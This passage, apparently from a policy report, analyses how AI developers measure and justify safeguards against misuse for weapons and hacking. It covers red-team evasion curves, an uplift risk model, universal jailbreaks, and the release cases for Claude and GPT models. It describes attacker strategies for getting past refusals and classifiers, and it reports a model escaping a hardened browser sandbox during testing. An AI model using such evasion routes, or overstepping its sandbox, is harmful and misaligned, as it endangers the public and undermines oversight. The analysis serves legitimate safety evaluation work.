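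Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent evading safeguards. The curve climbs slowly and steadily if the red-teamer needs a new jailbreak for every request, but stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply if they find a universal jailbreak.

Some of the rules are designed to favour the red team. Its members can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs answers in the order the project requires. They also see the score of each submission and can try again after a short wait. Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, but it works only if the red-teamers don't already know the right answers, and many would after months of continuous testing.

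The developer tests account bans separately, because constantly banning red-teamers would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers learn when the system would have banned them and continue with the same account. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The developer then adds that time to the main results for each would-be ban. If someone fulfilled ten requests in 40 hours with four would-be bans, and a new account takes 15 hours, the evasion cost of those ten requests is 100 hours.

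Finally, the developer combines the individual curves and extends them beyond the range of the test. The result is a distribution, because some attackers will get past the safeguards much faster than others.

### The uplift model

The uplift model converts evasion times into expected yearly harm. It compares the mitigated system with a world in which nobody releases the assistant:

Uplift = R(mitigated) − R(no AI)

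R(no AI) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(mitigated) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The symbols mean:

- **R:** the expected harm per year.
- **a:** the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks.
- **D:** the expected damage from a successful attempt, for example in deaths or dollars.
- **t and f(t):** the time an attacker invests, and how common each amount of time is among attackers.
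- **p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t):** the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds with no AI, with the unmitigated model and with the mitigated system.
- **r and Q:** the number of harmful requests fulfilled, and the number an attacker makes per unit of time with the unmitigated model.
- **E(r):** the time spent evading safeguards to have r requests fulfilled, taken from the red-team curves.

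Each integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The last equation moves the unmitigated curve to the right. Suppose an attacker makes one request a day and needs 60 extra days of evasion to get 30 answers. After 90 days, this attacker has the same chance of success as someone who has used the unmitigated model for 30 days.

The printed formula for R(no AI) contains p_pre instead of p_none. This is evidently a mistake, because Clymer and colleagues define R(no AI) as the risk when nobody deploys the assistant. Using the formula as printed would mean subtracting the unmitigated model's risk from the mitigated system's, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the release appear to lower risk.

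The last equation also needs a floor, because an attacker can always ignore the AI. If evasion is so slow that a year's effort yields only ten days' worth of help, the equation may give a zero chance of success, even though the attacker could have a better chance without the model. The developer should therefore use p_none(t) whenever the equation gives a lower value. Some attackers will waste months on failed jailbreaks and fall below this floor, but a cautious estimate shouldn't rely on that.

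### An invented example

Suppose attackers invest one, three or twelve months, with these chances of success:

| Time invested | Share of attackers | No AI | Unmitigated model | Mitigated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |

With safeguards, three months of effort achieve what one month would with the unmitigated model, so evasion takes up the other two.

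The average chance of success per attempt is 0.075% with no AI (0.25 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1%), 0.89% with the unmitigated model and 0.175% with the mitigated system. The unmitigated model adds 0.815 percentage points and the mitigated system adds 0.10, so the safeguards cut the added risk by 88%.

Suppose instead that the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, while the safeguards and every chance of success in the table stay the same. The added risk then falls from 1.195 to 0.25 points, a cut of 79%. The remaining added risk is two and a half times as high as in the first case, even though the percentage cuts look similar. With ten attempts a year, the release would add 0.010 successful attacks a year in the first case and 0.025 in the second. A developer with a limit of 0.02 would release the model only in the first case.

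Patient attackers matter so much because the safeguards reduce their added risk the least. The safeguards remove all the added risk from people who invest one month, 95% from those who invest three and 62.5% from those who invest twelve. In the first case, the year-long attackers are 5% of all attackers but account for three quarters of the remaining added risk. No red team can measure how common such people are, so the developer must rely on expert estimates.

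### When effort deters

A one-off delay makes little difference to a long project. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, so the roughly seven hours an AISI expert needed to break one system's biological safeguards would take up less than 2% of the project. But if an attacker needed seven hours for each of 90 requests, evasion would take 630 hours, longer than the whole project. A developer therefore needs to know both how long the first success takes and how E(r) grows with the number of requests.

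Evasion makes the model useless only when it takes more time than the model saves. In the example, an attacker with a year to spend has a 1% chance of success without AI, and a 2% chance after three months with the unmitigated model. Even if evasion took the other nine months, this attacker would be twice as likely to succeed with the model as without it.

Average evasion times can mislead too. Suppose evasion takes six months for everyone. Attackers who invest three months will get no help from the model and have a 0.1% chance of success. Now suppose half of them already have a working jailbreak, which gives them a 2% chance of success, and the other half would need twelve months. The average evasion time is still six months, but the average chance of success rises to 1.05%. Clymer and colleagues allow for this variation by treating E(r) as a random variable. A developer who replaces it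 with its average could underestimate the risk tenfold.

### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's six assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

The model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This is plausible for a novice trying to make a biological weapon but much less so for hacking, where an AI agent might do most of the work in hours. A developer can lower the cut-off, but it then has to estimate how many people would give up after a day or two.

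It also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time, but a model that makes an attack easier may encourage more people to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats the frequency of attacks as a separate risk factor. The cautious choice is to raise *a* only in the formula for the world with the assistant, because raising it in both gives a lower estimate of the added risk. If there would be ten attempts a year without the assistant and 20 with it, the first set of shares gives 20 × 0.175% − 10 × 0.075%, or 0.0275 additional successful attacks a year. Using 20 in both formulas gives only 0.020.

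The estimate assumes that attempts are independent of each other. The expected number of successes stays the same even if attackers tend to succeed in the same years. Ten attempts with a 1% chance each produce 0.1 successes on average either way. But the expected number rises if one attacker's progress helps the next, for example because they publish a jailbreak or a working method. The developer can allow for this by assuming that every attacker has the best method the red team found, though that doesn't cover methods the red team missed.

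Another simplification is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. It might also save attackers money, help them avoid detection or make a successful attack more destructive. If attacks with the mitigated system did twice the damage of attacks without AI, the added risk in the first case would be equivalent to 0.275 points instead of 0.10 (2 × 0.175 − 0.075). A developer can use a higher D for the world with the assistant, but red-team hours provide no evidence about how much higher it should be. The simplification also leaves out fear of arrest, which could make safeguards more effective than estimated here.

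In the risk model, attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an AI model without safeguards, only more slowly. Real attackers can drop the requests that the safeguards block best and look for those answers elsewhere. Letting red-teamers choose the easiest requests partly compensates for this. However, the risk model treats every request as equally useful, so this adjustment fails if the easiest request to get answered is also the one the attacker most needs. Weighting requests by their value to an attacker would help, but the weights would also depend on expert judgement.

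Finally, the model assumes a fixed number of requests per day, Q, with no benefit from making more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting Q at an upper bound, which is cautious when estimating how many answers an attacker can use before the developer patches a jailbreak. But in the equation for p_post, overestimating Q can make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Suppose each answer takes a day of evasion. Thirty days of work then take 60 days at one request a day but 120 days at three. A developer should therefore try low values of Q as well as high ones.

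Making every choice cautiously can greatly overstate the risk. If each of six choices overstated it by a factor of three, the final estimate would be 729 times too high, and a developer might withhold a model that posed almost no danger. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests would be "crying wolf". They describe their own version as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having no model. It is most useful for finding which inputs change the decision, as the share of patient attackers did in the example.

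### When safeguards suddenly fail

A published jailbreak could make these estimates obsolete immediately. Clymer and colleagues simulate a worst case in which a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen date, and from then on the mitigated system behaves like the unmitigated model.

The simulation gives attempts random start dates and moves each one along the mitigated curve until the jailbreak appears. The attempt then continues along the unmitigated curve, from the point with the same chance of success. In the invented example, an attacker three months in when the jailbreak appears has a 0.2% chance of success, the same as after one month with the unmitigated model. Two months later, the attacker's chance is 2%, the same as after three months with the unmitigated model. The printed pseudo-code adds the earlier 0.2% to the 2%, which counts the early progress twice and slightly overstates the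 risk.

Because attempts take months, the risk rises gradually. In the published example, it crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer needs one month to respond, so it has about two months to notice the jailbreak. The three-month figure comes from the example's chosen settings, not from observations of real attackers.

The simulation also assumes that an attacker's future progress depends only on the current chance of success and on which AI is available, and that the jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts begin or when. A widely publicised jailbreak might well attract more attackers, in which case the developer would have less than three months.

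Attackers could also save answers for later. Someone with a universal jailbreak might immediately ask every question they can think of, and they would still have the answers if the developer restricted access a month later. Saved answers wouldn't help with problems that arise only during laboratory work, but the developer's response would be less protective than it is in the simulation.

The argument fails for harms that take only days. Suppose ten attempts begin each month, and the developer has a month to respond after the safeguards fail. If each attempt takes three days, about nine will start and finish within that month with the unmitigated model's help, whereas none would if each took a year. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. This is a serious gap for hacking, where a capable model can quickly find and exploit a flaw. A developer would need either a much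 faster response or strong evidence that the safeguards are unlikely to fail suddenly.

### How much the unmitigated model would help

The weakest input is p_pre, the chance of success with the unmitigated model. Developers can measure evasion times by paying red-teamers, but they can't measure p_pre directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build weapons. They have to infer it from tests of the model's knowledge and trials with harmless substitutes.

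The best public evidence from a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked with non-dangerous materials on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

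The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

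Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggested a smaller benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after the trial because the planned tests had too little power.

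The models in the trial had no safety classifiers switched on. Hong and colleagues don't report removing the models' refusal training, so the participants used models with some of their safeguards but not all. Refusals probably mattered less than they would in an attack, because the tasks were ordinary laboratory work. The trial had no group with the classifiers on, so it can't show how much safeguards reduce uplift.

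These results would greatly lower the uplift model's estimate of added risk. If the unmitigated model in the invented example multiplied each chance of success without AI by 1.42, it would add about 0.03 percentage points of risk per attempt instead of 0.815, and even perfect safeguards could remove only that 0.03. With a factor of 2.62, it would add about 0.12 points.

There are several reasons not to use 1.42 as a general estimate of p_pre ÷ p_none. Multiplying a zero chance of success by 1.42 gives no uplift, yet safeguards are partly meant to stop people who would have no chance without AI. A small advantage could also accumulate over a long project. If AI made each of ten independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all ten would be 33 times as likely. The trial showed no sign of such rapid growth, though, since the estimated improvement for the three core tasks together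 was only a factor of 1.32. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models are now more than a year old.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports much larger gains on biology tasks that people do on a computer. Novices with AI often performed as well as experts or better, and the models' safeguards did little to hinder them. The two studies are compatible, since people can know what to do without being able to do it by hand. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The computer-task study also found that plausible but wrong answers often impeded novices more than refusals did. Wrong answers would slow an attacker down too, but a test that lets red-teamers resubmit without penalty will record little of that delay.

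To estimate p_none, a trial needs a group working without AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that lacked one. Beam's developer gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, and the plans made with Beam scored lower. This is some evidence that Beam adds little if attackers can already use Kimi K3. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to make uplift over conventional tools a standard measure of safety, which would require a group working without AI.

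### Later models of misuse risk

Researchers have since built models with a similar structure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose one for comparing companies' limits on dangerous capabilities. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

Expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a success. The estimate subtracts the harm that would occur without AI and adds up the differences. In the main calculations, AI can raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success, so they do not assume that the number of attempts stays fixed.

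They represent the type of release with a single multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for published weights. This is simpler than measuring evasion costs, but it doesn't distinguish impatient attackers from patient ones. To reproduce the invented example, the multiplier for safeguards would have to be 0.12 with the first set of shares and 0.21 with the second, even though the safeguards are identical.

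Anterola and colleagues chose the values in their hacking model themselves, as illustrations. They say the evidence is weakest on how much the conditions of release matter, which is the part of the calculation that includes safeguards. Even the harm from hacking without AI is very uncertain. They estimate it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1% increase could mean $1 billion to $10 billion. For biology, they found too little evidence to set a numerical limit. That is a strong reason to doubt any precise estimate of biological risk, including one from an uplift model.

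Directly measuring how safeguards affect uplift has also proved difficult. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examined whether an added safeguard improved biology assistants that already had the provider's own protections. In two set-ups using an Opus model, those existing protections accounted for the apparently good discrimination between requests. The added safeguard changed the results by −4.3 points in one set-up and not at all in the other. The paper concludes that its evidence doesn't establish a reduction in biological risk.

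A technical report from the research organisation GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, proposes rating the whole set of safeguards instead of calculating expected harm. It notes that current tests focus on the model and often leave out access controls and monitoring after release, and it sketches combined "safeguard levels" for judging whether protection is adequate against different attackers. These levels would avoid false precision and would count bans and identity checks, which refusal tests miss. But deciding which level is enough for a given model would still depend on the same uncertain estimates of uplift and of how long attackers will persist.

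## How developers argue that the remaining risk is acceptable

Under the approach of Clymer and colleagues, a developer estimates the expected harm from a release and compares it with a limit it chose in advance. In practice, developers mostly describe the limit in words. Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar process for the industry, in which a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold adds safeguards, evaluates them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That judgement depends partly on how the developer will release the model and on what other risks exist.

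Senior executives usually decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided on each release, and their decision then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decision.

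When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds", the company's governance bodies review and approve a response plan. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). According to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for developers, Google took the same precautionary approach with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, adding safeguards because the model might have reached the company's biological threshold. Google has also relied on restricted access for Gemini 4 Argon, at least initially.

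Anthropic doesn't put a number on the remaining risk because nobody has solid real-world statistics on the use of AI to make weapons. That is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of harm, but a developer could still set a threshold for something it can measure, such as the hours needed to find a jailbreak. Without one, readers can't tell which test result would have led Anthropic to withhold the model.

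### Anthropic's seven criteria

Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 is an early example of a full public argument for release. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic interprets its standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and to create significant obstacles to them. Its policy at the time also listed seven criteria.

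| Criterion | Evidence that Anthropic offered |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling: map the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe | Internal only |
| Defence in depth: use layers that catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training and live classifiers, plus bounties, offline monitoring and threat intelligence to discover jailbreaks |
| Red-teaming: show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help | Public challenge on an earlier system; automated tests and red-teaming before release |
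| Rapid remediation: find and fix jailbreaks promptly | A test of retraining the classifier |
| Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range | A list of developments to watch, without numerical limits |
| Trusted users: give equivalent assurance when vetted users have fewer safeguards | Manual vetting and monitoring for stolen credentials |
| Third-party environments: meet the criteria on partners' systems too | Internal only |

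The main red-teaming evidence comes from the public challenge of February 2025. The four people who got the model to answer all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Anthropic acknowledges that the system they attacked differed from the one it released. The released classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to beat.

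Anthropic ran a set of successful attacks from its bounty programme against both the release candidate and an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The earlier system blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate 98.3%, so the share that got through fell by about three quarters. This evidence is useful but indirect because the attacks were fixed, and people attacking the new classifiers from scratch might find weaknesses that the old ones didn't have. Anthropic's red-teamers did find several working jailbreaks. The company says that most of these led to much worse answers than an unguarded model would give, and that it had effective fixes for all of them.

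The release candidate also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 automated jailbreak prompts built from 25 biology questions. It blocked every prompt from an internal trial on planning an attack, but only 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions on two public benchmarks. The lower rates don't necessarily mean the safeguards failed, because the benchmarks exclude the most dangerous questions by design.

### The rapid-response test

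Anthropic expected people to keep finding jailbreaks, so it tested how well it could respond to them. It took about 16,000 prompts from Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming exercise and split them into an earlier and a later half. A language model generated variations on the earlier prompts, and Anthropic trained a classifier on these. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment could take days. The new classifier also made more mistakes on harmless requests. On one set of advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

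The test is good evidence that a patch can block attacks similar to those already known, but weaker evidence about what attackers would do next. The people who wrote the later prompts were trying to beat the old classifier, so they had no reason to avoid the patterns the new one had learned. The test also started with jailbreaks Anthropic already knew about, so it did not measure how long Anthropic would take to notice a new one.

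Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". The share of time depends on two quantities:

Share of time available = days until each jailbreak is fixed ÷ days between new jailbreaks

If a new jailbreak appeared every 30 days, Anthropic would need to find and fix each one within three to six days to stay within that range. The company says it can often make quick fixes in one to ten days. If each fix took ten days, a jailbreak would be available a third of the time.

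Even one day in ten is more than 36 days a year, so Anthropic's estimate is reassuring only if attackers need help over a long period. Anthropic assumes that they would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but it acknowledges that a novice might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without the model. An attacker willing to wait could also save up questions for the next jailbreak.

### Why Anthropic judged its safeguards sufficient

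Anthropic considers seven ways an attacker might get help and thinks a public universal jailbreak is the most likely. Without its classifiers, an attacker could find one with an internet search. There is strong evidence that the classifiers made finding one much harder.

An attacker could also find a jailbreak and keep it secret, buy one, abuse a vetted account, steal the model, or use a copy that someone else had stolen. They could also ask questions that look harmless but whose answers together give dangerous help. Anthropic calls all six routes unlikely, mainly on the basis of judgement.

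It argues that an attacker would have to find a secret jailbreak well before anyone who would report or publish it. Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, so someone who earned the top reward with 50 hours' work would make $520 an hour. However, the argument assumes that different people tend to find the same jailbreaks. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work, all equally easy to find, and bounty hunters report ten. An attacker's secret jailbreak has only a 10% chance of being among them. Training on the reported jailbreaks may also block many of the others, as it did in the rapid-response test, but nobody knows how many.

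Anthropic rejects a stricter reading of its policy that would require it to block every path to harm or stop every attack. It points out that the policy's requirements for monitoring and rapid fixes allow for defences that sometimes fail. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, though the company wrote the policy, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. It also concedes that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help from the model. It committed to reassess the whole argument at least once a year, and to investigate and act within 30 days if it learned of a change that could seriously weaken the argument.

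Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, organising it around safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Whether it pauses when safeguards fall short therefore depends partly on how far other companies have got.

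### OpenAI's case for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and treated all three models in the family as "High" in biology and cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing and expected further tests to find more. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

OpenAI argues in part that the Institute's testers had inside information that real attackers would lack. It also fixed the reported jailbreaks, said it would continue automated testing after release, and can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, so waiting for a test that finds none could mean never releasing a model.

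The rest of OpenAI's argument doesn't depend on robustness. OpenAI focuses on three catastrophic scenarios: an attack on industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It believes attackers lack the skills, money and staff for these operations, and that GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily remove those obstacles. In its tests, the models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI also found that the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so it wanted defenders to have the models before that changed.

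This is a good reason to think a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 would be unlikely to cause one of the three catastrophes, but it is less reassuring about attacks on ordinary companies. In the AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten. The Institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. OpenAI wants its safeguards to prevent moderately skilled people from attacking such targets on a large scale, and a universal jailbreak is a serious failure for that purpose.

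OpenAI also can't assume that attackers will need a new jailbreak for each step of a long attack, because some of the Institute's jailbreaks worked at every step. The remaining deterrents are the effort of finding such a jailbreak without inside information and the risk of a ban. OpenAI doesn't report a measurement of either.

The most prominent figure in OpenAI's case is the 700,000 hours of chip time its automated search used, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years. This measures the amount of computing, not the quality of the search. The search's best jailbreak worked on few hacking tasks, while the Institute's team often needed only hours to develop effective jailbreaks. OpenAI and the Institute may have tested different versions, but the Institute's success is a reason not to treat 700,000 hours as proof of a thorough search.

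OpenAI is right that a developer can't wait for perfect safeguards, but the developer could say in advance how many hours a skilled team should need to break them, and what access that team should have. METR's sample policy sets such a standard for biology: thousands of hours of red-teaming should fail to find a universal jailbreak. For hacking, it requires only best-effort refusals and filters, along with monitoring and identity checks for anyone who wants the advanced capabilities. METR warns that the measures in its sample may not be sufficient.

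### GPT-6 Astra and restricted access

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it could rely less on the model's limits to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. During testing, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. The security company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular still saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

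OpenAI says Astra's safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened critical systems. On a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In SecureBio's test, the system with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

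Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that gave help with exploits. The company says it put fixes in place. It estimates that one part of this work took 200,000 hours of chip time. That figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, so comparing it with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6 wouldn't show which search was larger.

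OpenAI also relies more on deciding who may use the model's most dangerous abilities. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating an exploit under the default safeguards, but 92% for vetted defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. On requests to test systems by simulating attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even in the programme, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests. OpenAI applies a stricter setting than the default to ordinary accounts that look risky.

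Restricted access makes strict safeguards less of a burden on defenders, who can apply for an exemption instead of losing the model's help. But it doesn't replace robustness when the public can use the same model. The 2.4% figure comes from people asking for help, not from a determined attempt to get past the safeguards. An attacker who finds a good jailbreak may be able to get the same abilities without joining the programme.

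Access restrictions can replace robustness only if a developer keeps the capable model away from the public. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5, but that does not stop an attacker who gets past the classifiers on Fable 5, the public version of the same model. In its sample policy, METR suggests the safer approach of sending dangerous requests from unverified users to a weaker model. Fable 5 does this, but the protection still depends on a classifier recognising the request.

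Vetting can fail too. If a programme has 1,000 approved accounts and a criminal has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking over each one in a given year, the chance that at least one is taken over that year is 63%. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to use extra security, but it doesn't report how often impostors pass its checks or criminals take over approved accounts. These rates matter as much for restricted access as attack success rates do for classifiers.

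Later in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the safeguards it had used for their GPT-5.6 counterparts, because it rated the new models "High" rather than "Critical" for hacking. On the fixed jailbreak tests, Sol refused 79.8% of the hacking prompts and 81.3% of the most severe biology prompts, while Astra refused 91.5% and 98.2%. Accepting weaker refusals from a less capable model makes sense for hacking but is harder to justify for biology, where OpenAI treats Sol as "High" too.

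### Measurement and judgement in the three arguments

Here is how the three cases for release support each of the five premises:

| Premise | Anthropic, May 2025 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The unmitigated model raises the risk | Judgement: Anthropic could not rule it out | Hacking ability measured; resulting harm judged | Hacking ability measured; resulting harm judged |
| 2. The tests resemble the threat model | Judgement, with expert advice | Judgement, with expert advice | Judgement, with expert advice |
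| 3. Dangerous help was rare or costly | Measured, largely on an earlier system | Measured, with a poor result for hacking | Measured, mostly by OpenAI and its chosen testers |
| 4. This would stop enough attackers | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement |
| 5. The result holds after release | Retraining measured; availability of jailbreaks judged | Judgement about future fixes and bans | Old jailbreaks retested; future ones judged |

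A better red-team result would strengthen premise 3 in each case but do little for premise 4.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published a redacted report, and OpenAI publishes summaries of internal ones. Both withhold details that could help attackers, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests match the threat model. Outsiders also depend on the developers for many of the results. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives OpenAI's own account of the AI Security Institute's jailbreaks. The card for Astra describes safeguard tests by SecureBio and the four private organisations, but none by the Institute.

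Government testers have limited power over releases. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules point out, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the UK's Institute has no regulation to enforce. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of the Center's opinion.

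The EU goes further. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report before it puts a model on the market. Besides justifying the release, the company must:

- compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities
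- include a safety margin that allows for people getting past the safeguards
- describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold
- provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The comparison is particularly valuable because it requires evidence on how much the safeguards reduce the risk. The samples would also help officials spot grading errors, although five are far too few to estimate an error rate.

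According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies must also have qualified outsiders test the model before release. These testers must have access to the model's internal signals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies are exempt if the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one, or if they can't find suitable testers after reasonable efforts.

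However, the code sets no maximum level of risk. Each company chooses its own criteria and may describe the risk in words such as "moderate". Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" to jailbreaks, which leaves as much room for judgement as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but under the code the AI Office can question the company's answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may also shape expectations outside Europe.

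The code is voluntary, and a company can show compliance with the law by other means. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Using these powers well requires people who can judge a safeguard test. In 2025 the experts who led the code's drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

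Companies send their full reports to the AI Office rather than the public, but the public can still learn about the models from independent researchers. The code requires companies to give a suitable number of these researchers free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't take legal action against researchers who follow the code's rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

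## Whether test results carry over to real use

Even a regulator with a developer's complete test results has to judge whether those results apply to the product people use and the attackers it will face. The argument for safeguards assumes that the tests resemble the real threat (premise 2) and that the results hold after release (premise 5).

### Changes between test and release

OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the AI Security Institute's six-hour jailbreak got past them. In the model's system card, OpenAI says a configuration issue in the version it supplied prevented the Institute from checking the final safeguards. OpenAI also says the launch version blocked every verified, high-severity jailbreak from its other red-teaming campaigns in hacking and biology, but retesting known jailbreaks doesn't show whether new ones would work.

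For a proper retest, the Institute would need the exact launch configuration, including the classifiers, their thresholds and the rules for restricting accounts. It would first replay the old jailbreak with variations, then search for a new one with the same access as before. If the fixes made no difference and the team still found a jailbreak every six hours on average, at a steady rate, it would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of finding nothing in 18 hours. The team would therefore have to search for about 18 hours without success to be 95% confident that the safeguards had improved at all, and for about 180 hours to be equally confident that finding a jailbreak now takes more than 60 hours on average. The six-hour figure comes from one search, so the true average before the fixes could easily have been higher, and the retest would then have to be longer.

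Retest results can also go out of date. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on BioTIER fell by about 15 percentage points within weeks. Developers can easily replay known attacks after every change, but they can't repeat a long human search for new ones that often, so they should at least state which version each result applies to.

One model can also come in several settings. GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, is GPT-5.5 with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI generally relies on the standard version's safety results, which it calls "strong proxies", and tests Pro separately only in certain cases. This is reasonable for refusals but riskier for estimating how much a jailbreak would help an attacker, because the AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 kept improving at hacking tasks as it was allowed to generate more text.

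The choice of test requests can even change whether a new model looks better than the old one. OpenAI measured how often its models followed its hacking policy on two sets of difficult requests:

| Requests | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from real use | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| Written for the test | 97.3% | 97.5% |

The newer model's error rate doubled from 3.6% to 7.2% on the requests from real use but barely changed on the artificial ones. The sets include harmless requests, so some of the additional errors may be over-refusals. But a developer that used only artificial requests would have missed the increase.

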